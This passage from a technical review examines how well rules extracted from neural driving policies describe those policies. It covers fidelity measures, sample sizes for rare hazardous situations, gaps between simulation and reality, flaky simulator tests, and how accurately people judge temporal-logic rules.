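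*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared driving systems' published scores on recorded data with their scores in simulation. Across seven systems, distance from the recorded human path did not reliably predict the simulation score. The system that stayed closest to the human path had the second-lowest driving score.

A newer score for recorded data did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It is based on collisions, staying on the road and progress. Even so, the system with the best safety results came third on recorded data and fifth in simulation, which deducts points for driving too slowly. Eight systems are a small sample, and the comparison is with human drivers rather than between rules and a network. Still, the results support the advice in the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*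 (2026) to use at least one test on recorded drives and one closed-loop test.

The reason to weight disagreements by consequence, as VIPER does, is that many are harmless. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) fitted rules to a network that drives an underpowered car up a hill in simulation. The rules disagreed with the network in about 8% of situations, yet the car reached the top in 99.8% of attempts.

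In their results for landing a simulated spacecraft, the trees that agreed more with the network landed the craft less often, so choosing trees by plain fidelity would have selected the worse ones. Trees fitted to ordinary recordings agreed with the network in 82% of test situations and completed 48% of landings. Trees fitted to a sample with about equal numbers of each action agreed in only 72% but completed 93%.

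For a safety review, agreement inside hazardous regions is probably the most useful of the four, and it is easy to misread. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that steer a group of simulated drones. The trees disagreed with the networks in 2.1% of situations, and only 7% of those disagreements came when another drone was within two grid squares. That sounds reassuring, but it depends on how often drones were that close. If they were in 1% of situations, the disagreement rate there would be

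0.07 × 2.1% / 0.01 ≈ 15%,

seven times the overall rate.

### How many situations a hazardous region needs

Suppose an engineer draws n situations independently from a hazardous region and the rules agree with the network in all of them. As with event-free hours of driving, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate p is the value at which the chance of this result falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

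Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact form, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that 3/n also works for subgroups of patients, such as an age group. A hazardous region is a subgroup of driving situations, so n has to be the number of samples in that region.

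Bounding the disagreement rate at 1% therefore takes about 300 samples from the region. If the region holds 1 in 10,000 of the situations the car meets, an engineer who samples at random needs about

300 × 10,000 = 3 million

situations to collect them. A random sample of 300 would have a 97% chance of containing none from the region at all.

These figures assume that none of the samples shows a disagreement. With one disagreement among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and keeping it at 1% while allowing for one disagreement takes about 470 samples. A 1% bound is also loose where a wrong rule could hide a crash. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes 3,000 samples from the region, or 30 million drawn at random.

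#### Successive states are not independent

Software that records ten states per second will record 300 states during 30 seconds behind one lorry. These states are nearly identical because the lorry, road and weather stay the same, and the gap changes by at most a metre from one state to the next. If the rules agree with the network in one state, they will almost certainly agree in the next, so the 300 states are much closer to one independent sample than to 300.

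Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each encounter supplies m states, and r is the correlation between results within an encounter, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) r).

With 300 states, 30 from each of ten encounters, and r = 0.9, the effective sample size is about 11. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is then about 24%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent states would give. An engineer who has seen no disagreements can't estimate r from the data, so the safest course is to count one state per encounter.

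The same problem arises when splitting data into sets for fitting and testing the rules. An engineer who assigns single states to the two sets at random will test the rules on near copies of the states they were fitted to. Assigning whole drives to one set or the other avoids this.

#### Targeted sampling

With a simulator, the engineer can place the car directly in the region instead of waiting for rare situations, draw the speeds, distances and lane occupancy independently from stated ranges, and record the network's action for each draw. Three hundred such draws provide as much evidence as 3 million random ones, apart from any errors the simulator adds.

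The bound holds only for the mix of situations that the engineer chose. Suppose the region is "time to collision under 2 seconds", and 15 of the 300 draws involve a stationary vehicle sticking halfway into the lane. Even if the rules and the policy agree in all 15, they could still disagree in about 18% of such situations. To bound that rate at 1%, the engineer has to treat these situations as a separate region and draw another 300 from it.

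Researchers who extract rules have developed less specific ways to spread out a sample. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues group the states that a network visits into clusters and choose clusters with equal probability, so that common situations don't dominate the data. They add random noise to each chosen cluster's centre, then run the network on the result to get an action. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on features scaled from 0 to 1, which would be 30 metres for a distance that ranges from 0 to 200 metres. In traffic, noise that large could easily put two cars in the same place, and someone would have to remove the impossible situations.

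Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, look for states on the boundary between two actions and label them with the network's choice. Boundary states are a good place to find a wrong threshold, such as a rule that sets hard braking at 20 metres when the network starts at 17. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, however, their method produced only 36 boundary points for nine actions, which is enough to start testing but far too few for a tight bound.

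### The pendulum study

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, show on a small scale that a decision tree can succeed at a task without behaving like the network it was fitted to. The study, a master's seminar project from July 2026, uses a simulated cart and pole rather than a driving task. A network balances the pole by pushing the cart left or right with continuously variable force. The researchers fitted a decision tree to the network's choices, with at most seven tests between the root and any leaf.

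They added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so that the data would show how the network recovers from trouble. They also gave the tree a predicate that combines the pole's angle with its tipping speed, because a tree that tests one quantity at a time handles that combination badly.

Both the tree and the network kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. But the network applied its force smoothly, while the tree, which has one fixed force per leaf, switched rapidly between pushing left and right. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this switching could wear out real hardware. A success rate doesn't measure this difference, but a passenger would notice at once if a car alternated between braking and accelerating in the same way.

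Even with fifty successes in fifty episodes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or nearly 6%. The 50,000 steps in those episodes don't lower this bound, because steps within an episode depend on each other. The researchers describe the correlation between the tree's force and the network's as strong but give no figure. They also claim to have proved that the tree is stable, but the pole swing they report contradicts their own failure threshold, so the claim needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

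### Rules refined to perform better

A tree or rule list that performs badly looks like a poor explanation, and researchers often refine it until it performs well. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, did this with a modified version of CN2, an older algorithm that finds if-then rules one at a time. Their version accepts any action that is at least 90% as probable as the network's most probable action. This allows much shorter lists, since one rule can cover situations where the network gives several actions similar probabilities. The tolerance is risky in a safety review because the network may give nearly equal probabilities to changing lane and braking gently when only one of them is safe.

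The first example is a grid of 20 by 20 squares, in which the learner walks to the top right corner. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for stepping into mud near the centre. CN2 first produced two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. Those rules fit the learned policy closely and give a good action almost everywhere, but from some squares they lead straight into the mud, which the policy avoids.

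Coppens and colleagues refine the rules by letting the learned policy act, noting where the rules would have given a different action, and refitting the rules responsible with those cases added. In the grid, this produced seven rules that steer the agent around the mud. Refinement there improved both the rules' performance and their match to the policy, because the added cases came from the policy itself.

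The researchers judge the result by its score in the task, though. In a Mario video game, the first ten rules relied too heavily on jumping, which is usually the best action but won't finish a level without moving right. The refined rules scored about as much as the network over 50 episodes, but they could still choose different actions from the network.

Refining extracted rules can make them describe the network less accurately if they are no longer fitted to the network's outputs. In a car-following task, Dhebar and colleagues extracted two or three rules that agreed with a network in 96.5% of test situations. They then adjusted the numbers in the rules to maximise reward, which was highest at a gap of 30 metres. The adjusted rules kept closer to that gap than the network did, so someone who read them as a description of the network would expect it to follow more steadily than it does.

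The same thing could happen with the four-rule car if an optimiser added a check for traffic from behind to rule 2 while the network still made no such check. The new rule would be safer, but as a description of the network it would hide the hazard that a reviewer might have found in the old rule.

Better performance can also come with different reasons for acting. Dmitruka and Freivalds' power-grid tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, against 37 for the network it copied. This may be partly because the network hadn't finished learning and sometimes chose poor actions at random, while the tree always gives the same action in the same situation. The researchers also fitted the tree only to situations in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so its leaves were used for difficult decisions.

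Measurements of which inputs mattered showed that the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. An operator who read the tree would get a clear but mostly wrong idea of what the network responds to. This doesn't matter if the tree runs the grid, but if the network does, the engineer should refine the tree to agree with the network rather than to improve its performance.

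### Proofs about the rules

A proof about an extracted tree applies only to the tree. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), a paper on extracting exact controllers from trained networks, separates three claims: that the controller's outputs match the network's on a sample, that the controller is correct, and that its correctness transfers to the network. A proof can establish the second claim for inputs of any length, but the third needs further assumptions that no finite number of experiments can establish.

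Farooq and Iqbal give a bound that links the tree to the network. Let ε be the disagreement rate per step and H the number of steps. While the tree and the network choose the same actions, they behave identically. The chance of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most H × ε. In the worst case, every disagreement leads to a collision, so

P(collision, network) ≤ P(collision, tree) + H × ε.

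For five drones flying for 200 steps, a model checker, software that works through a system's possible states, calculated the tree's collision probability as 0.3%. With ε at 2.1%, the upper bound on the network's collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2. The researchers acknowledge that this bound is uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1.

To keep the network below their 1% limit, H × ε would have to be at most 0.7%, which means a fidelity of at least 99.9965%. Confirming that would take about 86,000 independent samples with no disagreements.

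Since the bound was not useful, Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes. The networks' collision rate was 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. The rates of capturing every target differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. The collision result is good evidence about the networks in that simulated world, but an engineer could get it by running the networks without extracting a tree.

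A guarantee proven for one controller carries over to another if their outputs never differ by more than the first can tolerate. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) shows this for a network trained to copy a conventional controller. If the conventional controller stays safe despite any disturbance to its output up to a size ε, and the network's output is always within ε of the conventional controller's, the network is stable too.

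For extracted rules, an engineer would have to prove that the car stays safe when its braking differs from the rules by up to, say, 0.5 m/s², and that the network never exceeds this limit in any situation. A low average error is not enough. Proving that the limit holds means analysing the network, which extraction was supposed to avoid. The approach also does not suit tactical choices very well, since there is no small difference between changing lane and staying put.

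### The number of rules

More rules usually bring higher fidelity, with diminishing returns. In the drone study, trees limited to ten questions in a row reached 91.2% fidelity, and those limited to 15 reached 97.9%. Raising the limit to 20 added only 0.4 percentage points but increased the number of leaves from about 1,800 to 4,200, and both trees are too large for a reviewer to read in full.

Better predicates can help more than extra rules. With 15 questions and only the drones' raw measurements, fidelity was 78.2%. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from other drones raised it to 97.9% at the same depth. An engineer who finds low fidelity should probably look for a missing predicate before allowing a larger tree.

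The rule count can also mislead, because a short rule can be hard to understand. Dhebar and colleagues need only about one rule to balance a pole on a cart, but one of their rules divides the cart's position by the square of the pole's angle and adds a term containing the square of the pole's turning speed. A reviewer would find ten rules like "time to collision under 2 seconds" easier to check than that one.

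For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting only the parts of the tree that lead to leaves where collisions are likely. These parts have 8 to 15 nodes, few enough to read carefully. A reviewer who relies on them needs to know their fidelity in the situations they cover, because the 97.9% figure is for the whole tree.

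## What is lost when the rules come from a simulator

Engineers nearly always extract driving rules in simulation, and DAgger and VIPER practically require it. Both methods let a partly trained tree drive the car to see where its mistakes lead, which would be unsafe on a public road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, add that simulation lets engineers repeat rare and hazardous situations at lower cost and run many of them at once.

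The network is the same software in the simulator and in the car, so identical inputs should produce the same action. The simulator supplies everything else: the sensor readings, the behavior of other road users, the car's response to its brakes, and the situations that come up. An error in any of these may not change the fidelity score, because that score compares the rules with the network in the same simulated world.

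Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that such errors can create false confidence, when the simulator is easier than real driving, or false alarms, when it produces failures the real car doesn't have. Engineers waste time on false alarms, but false confidence is worse for a safety review, since an engineer who investigates a false alarm has a chance of discovering the mistake.

### A dry road in the simulator and a wet one outside

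Suppose the lorry ahead of the four-rule car changes lane and uncovers a stationary car 40 metres away. The automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), so the time to collision is 2 seconds and the car brakes hard under rule 1. Ignoring any delay, its stopping distance on a level road is

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction between tyres and road. With friction of 0.9, typical of a good dry surface, the car stops in about 23 metres. With friction of 0.4, as on a slippery wet road, it needs about 51 metres and hits the stationary car at roughly 33 km/h.

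If every simulated road is dry, rule 1 passes every test. It may also describe the network perfectly on both wet and dry roads, because training only on dry roads does not teach the network to brake earlier in the wet. Fidelity would then be 100%, but the car would still brake dangerously late on wet roads.

None of the four rules has a predicate for the road surface, either because the network ignores the surface or because friction never varied in the data. To find out which, the engineer can repeat the extraction with friction varying between, say, 0.3 and 0.9. If rule 1 comes out unchanged and the car now crashes in some runs, the network isn't allowing for grip.

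Smaller errors in vehicle physics are harder to spot. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent the same commands to a small-scale car and to its simulated copy. The simulated car travelled 30% further on the same throttle. Its turning radius was 45% too small to the left but only 14% too small to the right, perhaps because someone had calibrated it on right turns. Its braking distance was 12% too short on average, but the difference was 2 centimetres, with a spread of 6 centimetres.

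If a simulated car turns more tightly than the real one, it can swerve around an obstacle from a shorter distance. A rule for changing lanes to the left might therefore look safe in simulation with a threshold that is too low for the real car. Reviewers should ask for braking and turning measurements from the real vehicle alongside the simulated ones, with left and right shown separately.

### Sensing that is too good

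The same team drove the small car around an indoor track with obstacles, using two driving systems. One was modular, with a depth sensor and a separate planner. On a layout with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, this system failed in 4 of 8 real runs and in none of 8 simulated ones. The real car detected obstacles late, a problem the simulated sensor did not reproduce. When the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all 8 runs, and the gap between its path and the simulated one shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25.

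The other system was an end-to-end network trained on real camera images. On the same layout, it failed in all 5 simulated runs and in none of the 5 real ones, probably because the simulated images didn't look like its training data. In a room that wasn't in its training data, it failed in all 3 real runs but in none of the simulated ones.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested mixed reality, in which the real car drives on real sensor data with virtual objects added. Mixed reality reproduced the real failure count in all of these comparisons. The gap may have been wider because the car was tiny, the runs were few and the simulator wasn't fully photorealistic. The researchers still expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-scale cars and industrial simulators.

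*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared three lane-keeping networks on a 1:16-scale car and in its simulator. The networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the car's paths differed significantly. An engineer who compared only single decisions would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. Corrupted camera images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car, whereas adversarial images, deliberately altered to fool the network, were more disruptive in simulation. Engineers therefore can't correct simulated results with a single safety factor.

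For the four-rule car, the distortion depends on where the extraction software gets the time to collision. The easiest source is the simulator's record of object positions. Under the Rule 2 extracted from that record, the car changes lane when the time to collision is under 4 seconds. But if the real sensors detect a stationary car half a second late, and it comes into view at 4 seconds, the automated car won't respond until 3.5 seconds remain. A reviewer should ask whether each predicate came from the simulator's record or from the perception software that will run in the car. Extracting the rules once with each source shows how much the sensing affects them.

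### Scripted road users

Simulated drivers and pedestrians follow programs, and a policy can learn to depend on those programs. If every simulated driver brakes immediately when the automated car pulls out in front, training does not penalise the network for ignoring traffic from behind. "Free" in rule 2 then means only that nobody is alongside, and every simulated lane change still ends safely. On a real motorway, the driver behind may be looking at a phone and not brake in time.

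Some research setups use much simpler scripts. The tests in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) modelled pedestrians as static objects on the pavement. Rules extracted from such tests could not show what the car does when someone steps off the kerb.

Lane-change rules taken from a simulator may appear safe only because the simulated drivers are scripted to brake for the car. The printed rules do not show this, so the reviewer needs a description of how each kind of road user reacts to the car. The engineer can then repeat the lane changes with a following driver who brakes late or not at all. If collisions appear only in the repeats, the original runs were safe because the scripted driver braked in time.

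### The mix of scenarios

Someone has to decide how often each situation occurs in the simulator, and when a predicate is missing, that decision can reverse a rule. In the earlier example, the network changed lanes in 95 of 110 situations and braked gently in the 15 where a fast car was approaching from behind. With no predicate for that car, the software printed the more common action, "change lane".

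If the same network runs in a simulator with heavier traffic, where a fast car approaches in 70 of the 110 situations, the majority action becomes gentle braking, and so does the rule. The rule list now describes a car that stays put instead of one that pulls out, even though the network hasn't changed.

An engineer can detect a missing predicate by extracting the rules under two quite different traffic mixes. If a rule's action changes between them, the rule probably lacks a predicate. A weak majority in the counts next to the rule, such as 70 out of 110, also suggests this.

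### Runs that do not repeat

A simulator can also give different results when an engineer runs the same test twice. Software testers call such a test flaky. Amini and colleagues studied five setups based on two widely used simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They generated 1,000 tests per setup, or 100 for the slowest, ran each test ten times, and counted how many switched between pass and fail. The table gives the figure for the worst-affected requirement in each setup.

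| Simulator and driving system | Tests that switched between pass and fail |
|---|---|
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1% |
| CARLA, modular system (Pylot) | 6% |
| CARLA, built-in controller | 16% |
| CARLA, end-to-end network (Transfuser) | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver in traffic | 74% |

The researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. The others showed unstable control or small differences in ordinary driving, so an engineer can't simply discard them as glitches.

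*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) reports results from 128 CARLA scenarios, each run ten times with a newer end-to-end system. The number or type of safety violations varied between runs in 40 scenarios (31%). At one four-way junction, tiny differences in position led to a safe crossing in one run, a deadlock in another and a crash in a third. Some of the variation came from counting errors. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a barrier every time, but a faulty sensor recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions.

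None of 200 scenarios varied between repeated runs in MetaDrive, but MetaDrive is a simpler simulator, and the researchers used a simpler driving system in it. Their CARLA tests used an old version, and CARLA's developers say that later versions repeat more reliably. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still treats variation between runs as a significant problem in commonly used simulators.

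Extracted rules can change from run to run because the software records different situations each time. In the VIPER example, 28 of the 30 situations with a time to collision under 2 seconds came from the tree's own drives, in which another car cut in sharply. If no car cuts in when the engineer repeats the extraction, only 2 of the 2,000 situations have a time to collision that short. Even with VIPER's weights, those 2 make up about 1.5% of the sample, which is below the 2% pruning limit, so the software drops rule 1.

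Nobody could tell this from a single list, so the engineer should repeat the whole extraction, perhaps ten times, and print each rule with the number of times it appeared. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking the simulator itself before the main work starts by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run.

### One warning system in two simulators

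*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on how a change of simulator affects readable rules. The researchers tested the same pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm looked for dangerous scenarios by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. It produced 400 collisions or near misses in each simulator. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan cases and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC cases.

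The researchers then fitted a decision tree to each set to describe when the system fails. In the PreScan tree, the main condition was a car speed above 68 km/h, which covered 181 of the failures. In the Pro-SiVIC tree, most failures depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only condition that held in both simulators was that the system failed in every scenario at 72 km/h or more. A reviewer who saw only one tree would have had a clear account of the system's weakness, but one mostly different from the account in the other tree.

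The team also ran each simulator's scenarios in the other. Of the 236 failures from Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also failures in PreScan, but only 78 of the 229 from PreScan (34%) were failures in Pro-SiVIC. Minimum time to collision was the least consistent measure. For nearly half of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios, it differed by more than 3.5 seconds in PreScan, often because one simulated sensor never detected the pedestrian or because the pedestrian stayed far away. This matters for the four-rule car because all its rules depend on time to collision.

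These trees describe when a system fails, not which action a policy chooses, so they are only indirect evidence about extracted driving rules. Some of the difference between the trees may also come from the search algorithm, which explored different scenarios in each simulator. But the scene was very simple, and the researchers see no reason to expect better agreement in real traffic. They had no road tests to show which simulator was more accurate.

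### Tracing a decision to a simulated accident

Extracted rules describe when a car takes an action, but not which training experiences led it to do so. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) explain a driving agent's decisions by the simulated accidents that shaped them. Their agent learned in the CARLA simulator to drive a fixed 232-metre loop with four right turns, one parked vehicle and one pedestrian, who crossed in 80% of training episodes. It used a table of Q-values rather than a network, with entries for combinations of seven coarse features, such as speed and the gap to an object.

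The researchers logged every change to this table, so they could recompute it exactly with some events left out. This avoided rerunning the simulator, whose runs don't repeat. They defined "bad experiences" as collisions, road departures and minor hazards such as touching the edge of the lane. The trained agent completed the loop from 33 of 40 starting positions. When the researchers removed the bad experiences of the last 1,200 training episodes, it completed the loop from none. The result was the same when they kept the experiences but deleted the penalties.

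They also examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered agents failed. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences, or just their penalties, made the trained agent choose the failing action. The median group contained one experience. In one case, the agent braked and steered left because driving straight had taken it off the road in episode 435.

An explanation like this gives the reviewer a specific simulated event to examine. If the car left the road in episode 435 because the simulated tyres had too little grip, what the agent learned from it may not hold for real tyres, and a rule extracted from the agent's behaviour would not show this.

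The method has only worked for an agent with a small table of values, and the researchers expect that networks would require approximations. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in those final episodes. No test removed as many ordinary updates, so part of the collapse may come from losing so much data. Many choices were close to ties, so a small change could change them. In a further test, the trained agent took over shortly before a failure and prevented the failure in only 3 of 9 cases, though it prevented none without the explaining experiences. The researchers trained the agent once, on a loop without left turns, and never tested it outside CARLA.

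### Dangerous states that roads rarely supply

Road data is still a poor substitute for simulation. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, showing that an automated vehicle's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and a software change can require new evidence. Road testing also exposes the public to the failures testers are looking for. A simulator lets an engineer sample a hazardous region directly.

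Simulation is especially suitable for rule extraction because the engineer mostly wants to know what the network does in a given situation, and the simulator runs the real network. Even a simulator with the wrong friction can show that the car waits until 2 seconds before braking hard. Variation between runs can also help. With the modular system in CARLA, Amini and colleagues found 66 tests that violated the safe-distance requirement when they ran each test ten times, but only 19 when they ran each once. Stocco and colleagues found they could halve the number of physical tests by using the networks' uncertainty in simulation to choose which ones to run.

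These are good reasons to look for hazards in simulation, but not to trust a simulation that finds none. A simulated crash gives engineers something specific to try on a test track. If the car doesn't crash, they still need to know whether the simulator could have produced the kind of crash they were looking for.

### What makes simulated rules credible

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to document the limits of their simulation tools, and it comes with draft guidance that covers "simulation credibility frameworks". In general, such a framework is a structured way to show that a simulation is good enough for a particular use. The guidance adds no obligations. A manufacturer should expect to justify its simulator with an argument, as with the rest of the safety case, rather than by reaching a single accuracy score that makes all virtual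 results count.

The argument for trusting a simulator has to fit what the simulator is used for. Realistic camera images, for example, don't make simulated braking distances credible. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality and found that 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation. But only 61 studies measured more than one aspect of the gap, such as both sensor data and safety outcomes, and even measuring several aspects doesn't show which differences would change a test result.

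One check on extracted rules is to move the network to a second simulator, extract the rules again with the same predicates, and compare the actions and thresholds. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) calls such paired simulators *digital siblings*. Borg and colleagues recommend relying mainly on results that hold in more than one simulator. That is sensible for claims that a system is safe, but risky for hazards, because it would have dismissed 151 of the 229 failures found in PreScan. A hazard found in either simulator should stay open until someone has tested it with a real car or otherwise explained it. Agreement between simulators also proves little if both have only dry roads.

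Road logs can reveal errors that two simulators share. For each recorded moment, software can work out which rule applies and whether the network did what the rule predicts. Rule 4 may apply in millions of recorded moments and rule 1 in only a handful, so the engineer should report the results for each rule separately. Logs also provide real values for the parts of the simulator that the rules depend on: how much distance the car needed to stop in the rain, how early it detected a stationary vehicle, and how hard other drivers braked when it changed lane.

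Each rule also needs a stated range of validity. For rule 1 and a stationary object, the car stops in time if

delay + v / (2μg) ≤ 2 seconds,

where the delay is the time between the rule applying and full braking. The highest safe speeds on a level road are:

| Friction | No delay | Delay of 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 127 km/h | 95 km/h |
| 0.7 | 99 km/h | 74 km/h |
| 0.4 | 57 km/h | 42 km/h |

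If the car in the example has a delay of half a second, its speed of 72 km/h is just within the range at a friction of 0.7 and far outside it at 0.4. The manufacturer could lower the car's speed in the wet, make the car brake earlier or exclude slippery roads from the ODD. Each would need its own evidence, including evidence that the car can detect when the road is slippery.

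## Whether reviewers find hazards by reading rules

Even a rule list that matches the policy and states a range of validity for every rule makes a car safer only if a reviewer notices the hazards in it. In the four-rule car, rule 2 sends the car out in front of faster traffic, and the reviewer has to notice that the rule is missing a condition. Researchers have rarely tested whether people can find such omissions. The most relevant experiments used small games instead of traffic, and most participants did poorly.

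### Judging rules in capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move. The rules are in signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic that can express numbers and time limits. In each of 30 cases, the participant saw a starting map and a set of rules and chose one of three answers:

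- The rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can obey them.
- The rules are invalid, because some plan obeys them and still loses.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give about 33%. But half the cases were valid, so anyone who answered "valid" every time without reading the rules would have averaged 50%.

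People approved rules too readily. They were usually right about valid rules (Cohen's d = 0.82) but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Cohen's d is a difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

Suppose the rules require the agent to reach the flag within 20 steps and to be home by step 40. Many routes obey these rules and win. But if a red agent stands near the flag, at least one route obeys the rules and runs into it, so the rules are invalid. A reader who imagines one sensible route, sees that it works and checks no others will approve them. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants did something like this. A reviewer who pictures only an ordinary lane change under rule 2 could easily make the same mistake.

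The researchers presented the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder, but all the rules were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28), and some of the familiar participants still scored poorly. The familiar participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Participants overall were slightly more confident when they were right (effect size 0.09). Rechecking only the verdicts that reviewers felt unsure about would have missed most of the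 errors.

### Making readers construct examples

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge rules better when they have to construct examples. Fifty-five people completed the study, each judging ten sets of rules as valid or invalid. A blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red agent. The rules were 43 to 97 symbols long, longer than in the earlier study.

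A control group only gave verdicts. Two other groups also had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed them before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the rules.

| Group | People | Gave up | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 17 | 4 | 20 minutes | 62% |
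| Routes, no check | 18 | 3 | 36 minutes | 66% |
| Routes checked by software | 16 | 1 | 40 minutes | 67% |

The times and accuracies exclude the eight people who gave up, and the table excludes four others who talked through their reasoning aloud. Overall accuracy was 65%. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Drawing routes took about twice as long and brought at most a small gain. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60 to 70% unacceptable for most real uses.

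In the group without a software check, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the rules they were meant to obey. Participants who drew correct routes were more likely than others to judge valid rules correctly, but less likely to judge invalid rules correctly. Those who misjudged invalid rules despite drawing correct routes understood the rules well enough to find a winning route that obeyed them, but missed the losing route that the rules also allowed. Some participants apparently answered "invalid" correctly for the wrong reason, relying on a losing route that the rules forbade.

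Reviewers of driving rules could make both mistakes. Three simulated lane changes that end safely don't show that rule 2 is safe. If a reviewer objects to a rule because of an imagined crash, someone should run the policy in that situation to see whether the crash can happen.

#### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

It would be wrong to conclude that readers improved by 20 percentage points between the two studies. The first offered three answers and the second only two, which raises the score from guessing from 33% to 50%. One simple correction subtracts the guessing score and divides by the remaining distance to 100%:

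first study: (0.45 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.18

second study: (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30

Most of the remaining gap could come from other differences. The correction assumes that people guess evenly among the answers, but people who favour "valid" don't. The second study dropped participants who gave up, which probably raised its average. On the other hand, it used longer rules and, in the group with software checks, counted a guess after giving up on a question as wrong. The games, instructions and payments also differed.

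The tendency to approve did not clearly reappear in the second study, where accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. But that study collected fewer than a third as many verdicts, so it was less likely to detect a difference. Siu and colleagues found a similar tendency when they reanalysed data from another group's earlier experiment, and they cite older work that found it among computer scientists trained in a different formal language. Approval bias is therefore a reasonable worry for driving reviews, though its size is uncertain.

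### Misreading temporal logic

The reanalysed data came from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining temporal logic in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the subject. The study tested students on a university logic course and researchers who had used temporal logic before. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

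| Share of wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Participants were better at reading formulas than writing them, but each task involved a single formula about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. A reader who gets 15% of formulas wrong has only about a 20% chance of getting ten in a row right, if the errors are independent.

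Many mistakes came from words that people supplied or dropped without noticing. A common one was "always", which is the G at the front of the earlier formula about braking within half a second. Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment of the drive, so a reader who mentally supplies the missing "always" will approve a requirement that lets the car ignore every later obstacle.

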